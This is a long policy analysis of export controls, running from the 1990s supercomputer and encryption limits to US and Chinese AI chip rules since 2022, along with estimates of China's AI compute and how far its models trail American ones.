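Ordinary processors soon overtook the old limits. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, at least twice the legal threshold for a supercomputer six years earlier. Manufacturers expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn. A server with four of those chips would reach about 24,000 MTOPS, well above the limit for civilian buyers that had applied until that February. Companies planned to sell tens of thousands of such chips and machines a month, too many for officials to track individually.

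Officials tried to stay just ahead of this market. They set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected 26,000 MTOPS machines to be common by early 2001. But they relied on the industry's forecasts, and computer companies had an interest in predicting that fast machines would soon be widespread.

The 1996 relaxation rested largely on a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be by 1997. One reason was that owners resell machines after about two years, and the manufacturer then loses track of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study offered no data for this conclusion. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily get unrestricted machines above even 2,000 MTOPS from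 foreign suppliers.

Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had used parts anyone could buy to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the US government set the following year. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that controlling single machines while ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". GAO agreed in 2000 that the export control system was ineffective.

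Two years later GAO criticised the government for giving countries machines that they had found hard to build themselves. The two positions are compatible, because a country that could assemble 70,000 MTOPS from personal computers might still want a smaller commercial machine. Clusters of that time needed a lot of manual work to run, because they lacked the software that a manufacturer supplies with a complete machine. They also did worse on problems whose parts must constantly exchange results.

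The last large increase in the US limit, to 190,000 MTOPS, went beyond what the market offered. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors checked the claim that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, approaching 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002. They found that only one of the ten companies the government had named was making one. The United States had also acted alone, as other Wassenaar members kept their limit at 28,000 and the group did not agree on 190,000 until December 2002.

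The limit rose much less smoothly than computer performance. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in two and a half. Averaged over the six years, it doubled about every 15 months, close to the pace of improvement in computers. The rapid increases at the end therefore look like the limit catching up with the technology.

### Whether any step released a jump

The 1996 relaxation is the best case for checking whether looser limits led to a burst of purchases. The US government approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sold 77 such machines to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

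But most of these machines were not very powerful. About 85 per cent of the high-performance computers the US exported anywhere in that period ran at 2,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. American officials believed that China could already build machines of about 2,500 MTOPS and India of about 2,000, so a typical import was at most twice as fast as China's best domestic computer, or two and a half times as fast as India's. Dozens of reliable commercial machines were useful to China, but they did not put it years ahead of where it had been.

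Some of the exports went to weapons designers, including 17 computers that an IBM subsidiary illegally sent to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997 Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of weapons, called this the first such tightening in recent history. In July 1998 the Justice Department announced that the IBM subsidiary had pleaded guilty and been fined $8.5 million.

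Outsiders cannot tell whether the machines sped up any weapons programme. In 1998 the US Department of Energy judged that computers like these could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests and designers had to rely on simulation. American inspectors could not find out what Chinese buyers did with their machines. By January 2002 they still had more than 700 checks to do in China, whose government decided when they could visit.

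The steps also varied in importance in ways that their size in MTOPS does not reflect. The rise from 20,000 to 28,000 in August 2000 was the smallest in the table, yet researchers had found 47 American military applications running on computers in that range. Some of those programs would probably have worked on slower machines, so the count measures what the US military used rather than what a rival needed.

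The January 2002 easing released almost no pent-up demand. In 2001, when machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more still required a licence, the Commerce Department received only 16 applications for them. It approved 15, six of them for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

Chinese supercomputing improved very quickly soon afterwards. In the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, China's best machine rose from 43rd place in November 2002 to 10th in June 2004. This is the closest thing to a jump after any of the steps, and the timing is consistent with the 2002 change having caused it. However, Chinese engineers built these machines by linking many ordinary American processors, whereas the 2002 change mainly made it easier to export large factory-built servers. China's growing wealth and its spending on research probably explain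 more of the rise.

A sudden end to the embargo could in principle have had a much larger effect. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a country 3 to 10 years behind could buy machines 4 to 100 times as fast as its own on the day the limits end. Russia never made such a leap. The limits rose in stages, mostly after clusters or cheap servers had made the old ones pointless, and by then few Russian institutes could afford the best machines.

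These limits controlled where computers went, but American and Japanese companies kept making faster machines and selling them elsewhere, so no hardware overhang built up worldwide. A cap on AI training runs that applied to every developer would also hold back the leaders, so the computer limits provide little evidence about what would happen when such a cap ended. They are better evidence about a country cut off from chips that others can buy, which is the situation US rules have aimed to create for China since 2022.

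### Encryption from munition to retail product

The United States also restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption products as munitions, and in practice companies could easily export only those with keys of up to 40 bits. Americans could use keys of any length at home, so browser makers offered a 128-bit version for them and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

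Under a fixed limit on key length, encryption protects its users less every year, because faster computers can try more keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Meanwhile, shopping and banking were moving online. According to a note by the law firm WilmerHale, foreign companies already sold comparable encryption under looser rules, so American exporters lost business and the limits did not keep strong encryption from anyone determined to get it.

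The rules also led to disputes over the constitutional right to free speech. An engineer, Philip Karn, got permission to export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. A mathematician in California, Daniel Bernstein, and a law professor in Ohio, Peter Junger, sued for the right to publish their own programs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts in those two states let challenges proceed and treated source code as protected speech, while other courts dismissed similar claims. The outcome generally depended on whether judges saw the code as an expression of ideas or as a working device.

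President Clinton loosened the rules while these cases were going on. At the end of 1996 he moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would give the authorities access to keys, a condition the government dropped in 1998. In January 2000, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) explains, the government let companies sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals, in most cases after a single technical review. They could sell widely available retail products even to foreign governments. Another rule that October made exports to 23 countries easier still.

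That was a far bigger step than any of those for computers, because it removed the limit on strength for most buyers at once. Foreign users could soon download the same 128-bit browsers as Americans, so the quality of the encryption available to them jumped. Use of encryption spread much more slowly. According to Mozilla, the share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections did not pass one half until early 2017.

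The export rules can't explain most of that delay, because Americans had always been free to use strong encryption, yet most of their web traffic was unencrypted too. Website owners had to pay for certificates and faster servers, and many saw no need. Foreign buyers who cared most about secrecy could already get strong products elsewhere, so there was little unmet demand when the new rule took effect.

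Products weakened to comply with the export law stayed in use after the law ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the short keys once meant for export, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

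## US and Chinese rules on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. BIS writes and enforces these rules, as it did the MTOPS limits. The Biden administration kept tightening them until it left office in January 2025. President Trump has since loosened and tightened them several times, and the Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying some of the chips that the United States allowed.

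### How the rules rate a chip

BIS rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is roughly the same for both. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres.

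Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A milder tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's H100 works out as follows:

1. At 16 bits, the chip's peak is about 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second.

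2. Twice 495 times 16 is about 15,800. The exact TPP is 15,832.

3. That is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, so a seller needs a licence to send the chip to China.

4. The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. It would therefore need a licence on the second test too.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall just under the thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density is about 2.9. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100, and the speed of generating text depends heavily on memory. The H20 was therefore much worse than the H100 for training but quite good for inference, a difference that neither TPP nor density measures.

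The 4,800 threshold has not changed since October 2022. The A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, exceeded it by 4 per cent, and the newer B200 reaches 7.5 times the threshold. Officials in the 1990s raised the MTOPS limit to keep up with the market. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach in September 2022, saying that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead. With a fixed threshold, each new generation widens the gap between the chips China can buy freely and the best ones on sale elsewhere. It also increases the jump in chip performance available to China if the United States suddenly removed the threshold.

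### Foreign factories, listed companies and chipmaking machines

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, the foreign direct product rule applies even to foreign goods with no American parts if they are the direct product of American software, technology or essential factory equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so in practice the rule also covers chips made by Taiwan's TSMC.

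Sellers need a licence to supply specified goods to organisations on the Entity List. In October 2022 BIS applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list (Holland & Knight, *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China*, 2022). In December 2024 BIS added another 140 organisations, most of them Chinese. A listed company can set up a subsidiary under another name, which is a standing weakness of such lists.

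If the US restricted only chips, China could still buy the equipment to make its own. The October 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking machines and barred Americans anywhere in the world from helping certain advanced chip factories in China, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. The Netherlands and Japan, which make machines that American companies do not, adopted narrower controls in 2023. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit next to an AI processor. A Chinese factory that can make good processors still needs this memory to supply them with data fast enough.

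The chip limits restrict what China can import, and the limits on chipmaking machines and memory restrict what it can build up at home in the meantime. A government that wanted to avoid a jump when it lifted the chip limits would have reason to keep the limits on machines and memory.

### Tightening from 2022 to January 2025

Under the first version of the chip rule, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP exceeded 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the rule by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying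 And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The new rule also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and officials were to refuse licences for China by default.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, and controlling the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Eighteen allies were exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, and most other countries could receive small orders. A customer could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

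Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove most of it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule was the broadest limit on compute any government had adopted, but the administration abandoned it before its main requirements applied to anyone, so it created no pent-up demand.

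### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. The order covered chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed, so it partly corrected the omission in the performance test. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Trump said Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales.

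Nvidia also wanted to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip that reportedly has half the computing power of the B300. The White House refused in November 2025. But on 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

The rule that the Federal Register (2026) published on 15 January replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X just fits at 20,919. The B30A would not, since half the B300's rating is about 27,000. Sellers must also meet several conditions:

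- They may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to customers in the United States.
- Making the chips for China must not take factory capacity away from American buyers.
- The recipient must screen its own customers to stop barred organisations from using the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

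The volume condition ties Chinese purchases to American demand for the same product. American companies were already moving to Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could not have sent China unlimited numbers of H200s even if Chinese orders had surged.

| Period | Most powerful Nvidia AI chip that China could legally buy | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls of 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
| 2023, until the October rule | H800 | 15,832 |
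| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker chips only | Below 2,368 |
| July to December 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |

The maximum rated speed of the chips that Chinese companies could legally buy fell by 85 per cent after October 2023, then rose 6.7-fold when BIS opened the way to H200 sales. The increase was the kind of abrupt release that the overhang argument depends on, and was larger than any single step in the tier 3 computer limits between 1996 and 2002. But it only restored the rated speed available to Chinese companies in 2023. The maximum rose from a fifteenth of the B200's rating to a little under half, still below what American companies could buy.

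BIS reversed itself more quickly on the Entity List. In September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended that extension in November, after Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a later notice prolonging the suspension. US chip policy had kept tightening from October 2022 to April 2025, but it then loosened from May 2025, tightened in September, loosened again from November and tightened in November 2026.

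### Denying compute or keeping China dependent

BIS says the October 2023 rule aims to stop China from getting technology it could use to modernise its military. Supporters of denying China chips apply this reasoning to AI in general, because the same chips train commercial and military systems and nobody outside a data centre can see which kind it is training. They also argue that chips are scarce. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act in 2025 to give American companies first claim on advanced chips, ahead of buyers in China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that got it removed from that year's defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

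The opposing camp wants Chinese developers to keep using American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly argued that selling more of them in China benefits the United States. Sales there pay for research, and developers who write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, find it hard to switch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them addicted to its technology, while withholding its best ones.

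In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), a former member of Congress compares chip controls to satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US restrictions. He thinks chip controls have given Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a similar opportunity. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

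The parallel is imperfect. Other countries could already build good satellites in 1998, whereas Chinese chip factories lack the best lithography machines, which the equipment controls are meant to keep from them. China had also been spending heavily on a domestic chip industry long before 2022. But the controls changed what private companies wanted. A Chinese internet company that could buy any Nvidia chip had little reason to spend money adapting its programs to Huawei's.

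The reversals damage both strategies. Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips works only if they believe that supplies will continue, and a company that suddenly lost access to the H20 has reason to prepare for losing the H200, even while it can buy it. A strategy of denial needs restrictions to stay in place, since buyers can stockpile whenever sales resume. If the two camps keep taking turns setting policy, Chinese companies will have both the motive to develop substitutes and periodic chances to fill their data centres with American chips.

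### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent time on one in another country. The 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out computing power. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet this demand. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

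BIS filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Access by companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo counts towards that total too. Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the seller knows.

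Each H100 counts for 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Running at its theoretical peak for a year, a cluster of that size would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The rule would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting a very large training cluster without a licence, but the company could still run existing models on a modest number of chips. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting one big cluster into several small ones. A customer could perhaps still rent from several unconnected companies, which would be awkward for a single training run but would work for inference.

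The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt, but the supplier must report them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement with exceptions for approved organisations. The rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made at foreign factories.

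This limit is less secure than its wording suggests, both politically and legally. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of a split within the government, and the rule could be reversed if the balance among the president's advisers changed. BIS also used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to let it regulate such services. It now maintains that renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If a court disagreed, or held that BIS cannot regulate such services at all, a large supply of compute could become available again on the day of the ruling.

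The existing data centres would remain even if the software rules around them were lifted. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those that fail will probably rent the same machines to other customers, which would slow a return to Chinese customers, but the return would not require any new construction.

### Bills that would fix limits in law

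Trump could reverse most of these decisions without asking Congress, and many members want to change that. Three bills have been moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, partly by requiring ways to check where chips are. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions about overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act.

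According to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott approved the bills on 3 December 2026. He was the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, but both houses still had to vote on the whole package. Support for the bills had grown because of the Democrats' victory in the November elections and suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had helped divert Nvidia chips to China.

The Overwatch bill, as introduced in the House, would require officials to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block a sale by joint resolution, but it would often need a two-thirds majority to override a presidential veto. A later version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress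 Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

A ban in law would prevent a repeat of the overnight approvals of 2025. But it could also create an expiry date that buyers and sellers can prepare for, as Japan's naval designers prepared for the end of 1936. At the recent rate of improvement, a dollar would buy about 1.8 times as much computing power after 18 months. That alone is a small backlog, but buyers could also have much more money waiting to be spent. Trump has spoken of selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). By then the chips would be an old generation, so selling them would resemble the H200 decision more than a full opening.

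### Beijing's limits on the same trade

When the United States reopened sales of the H20 in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained hidden means of tracking or disabling them. Nvidia denied this. Officials then urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and in September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Later that autumn the government reportedly required data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips. China held up imports of the H200 in January 2026, then approved limited purchases.

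By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. A US licence therefore does not ensure sales. Beijing has a reason to hold down demand for Nvidia's chips, because orders that go to Nvidia do not go to Huawei and smaller Chinese chipmakers. The government put 344 billion yuan, almost $50 billion, into a third state chip fund in 2024, and it wants the factories it funds to have customers.

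The policy has not yet ended the dependence that Lutnick hoped to preserve. Singh reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips in 2027, while other large companies still rely heavily on CUDA. If Chinese chips fell badly short, Beijing could quickly lift its guidance, because it has never been a published law with a fixed term. A sudden large flow of American chips would require both governments to allow it at the same time. That makes it less likely, but still possible, since the two negotiate about trade constantly.

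China also limits exports of materials that the United States needs for chips and weapons. In December 2024, a day after the American rule on memory and chipmaking machines came out, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened checks on graphite. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite. In April 2025, China added licence requirements for seven rare earth elements, which it widened that October.

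The two governments soon began bargaining over these controls. In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the minerals ban for a year. It kept the general licence requirements and a ban on sales for US military use, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American manufacturers could stockpile minerals during the suspension, much as Chinese companies could stockpile chips when Washington allowed sales of a better one.

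According to the Straits Times report, Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. A chip limit could likewise end abruptly as a concession in an unrelated dispute, however much unmet demand had built up. But the United States did not give way on rented chips in November 2026, and China's first response was mild. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying that the new rule broke an understanding between the two leaders, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January.

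## What the chip controls did to Chinese AI

The export rules determined which American chips Chinese companies could legally buy. Their total computing power also depended on what they bought before each rule took effect, what Huawei could manufacture, and how many chips they smuggled in or rented abroad. Only the legal purchases are known with any confidence.

### Counting China's chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up four sources of supply in H100 equivalents.

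| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Company reports provide much of the evidence for legal imports and Chinese chips. For smuggled and rented chips, the author, Aqib Zakaria, guessed a range for each unknown quantity and had a computer draw random values from those ranges many thousands of times. One piece of news can shift the results a good deal. When US prosecutors described a scheme worth about $2.5 billion, his median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

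Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need for their work, and he too arrived at 2.8 million. The two men did not compare numbers until they had finished, so the agreement is some reassurance, though Corvino admits that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute run from 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and finds that the share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute made since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, would be 14 per cent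 of a world stock of 20 million. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China at about 15 per cent in 2024 and expected little change through 2027.

China's stock has grown since April. The Institute for Progress puts it at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Officials at a Chinese computing conference put it at 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146 per cent (about 2.5-fold) in a year, as 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) reports. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so if they meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 2.6 million H100s. The world's stock has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so China's share of it has probably been falling.

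### Buying ahead of each rule

Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s, equal to 62,000 H100s, between 2020 and October 2022. Over the next year, while they could still buy the A800 and H800, they bought the equivalent of 155,000 H100s, about five times as much per year. Some of this was stockpiling, but we can't tell from the totals how much, because companies everywhere were ordering more chips after the release of ChatGPT.

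Legal purchases of computing power then almost stopped growing. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s in the fifteen months or so before April 2025, but the chip is so slow that these equal only 224,000 H100s, or about 180,000 a year. This conversion understates the H20's value for inference, where its fast memory helps. But the October 2023 rule clearly held back the legal supply of computing power for training during a worldwide boom.

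Huawei's purchases of parts are better evidence of stockpiling. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the computing. Huawei's 910C chip uses two, so this was enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from Samsung before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of these stocks in 2026, so the memory controls may not have their full effect until 2027, more than two years after BIS announced them.

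### What Huawei can make

In Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, with Huawei's output equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if we take the top of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the bottom for Nvidia.

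Memory is the tightest constraint. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, also cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

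Outsiders have underestimated how many chips Huawei can make. McGuire, writing after Trump announced the H200 sales, treated 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, as a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. McGuire's conclusion that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia still holds, because Nvidia's output is so much larger, but precise forecasts of Chinese production deserve some suspicion.

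### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One method added up alleged cases, which totaled almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gave a median of 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, and gave a median of 700,000.

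The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 per cent, and says the evidence cannot show where in that range the true share lies. Almost nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports about Megaspeed. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

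Other estimates are similar, but they partly rely on one another. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Zakaria used that figure in his own total, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

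Rented chips are even harder to count, since cloud companies do not publish who their customers are. Zakaria's figure of one million rented chips was more than a third of China's total in April. By November, ChinaTalk had a new model and put the share at a fifth. The Institute for Progress projected that the share would be a quarter at the end of 2026 and, as Singh reports, a third by the end of 2027, but it made these projections before BIS restricted such rentals.

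Chinese developers can probably use rented foreign chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre. But the chips in a training run, which exchange data constantly, can all be in one building, and the developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* now treats rented clusters as especially useful for training, because they are much larger than clusters of Chinese chips. It puts them at a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use for their most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100s.

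### How far Chinese models trail

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI had earlier found that the lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. So the gap has varied a lot, but it has neither closed nor clearly widened since the controls began. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, despite talk of China catching up.

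The size of the lag depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only five points behind the leader in February 2025. By March 2026 the gap was 39 points, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). That is a small gap, since a model with a 39-point lead wins about 56 of every 100 votes. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, performed well below the newest American models at cyber tasks. Like most of China's best models, K3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

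### DeepSeek under the controls

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. R1 started from V3 and learned to reason at length by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. It rivalled the best American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the alarm was about the low cost. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. That covered the final run, which used 2,048 H800s for roughly two months, but not the earlier research and experiments.

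DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay from the H800's links, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with the US rules. This is a direct example of an export rule redirecting effort. But DeepSeek also saved a lot of computation through choices that any developer has a financial reason to make, with or without export controls. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and it does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

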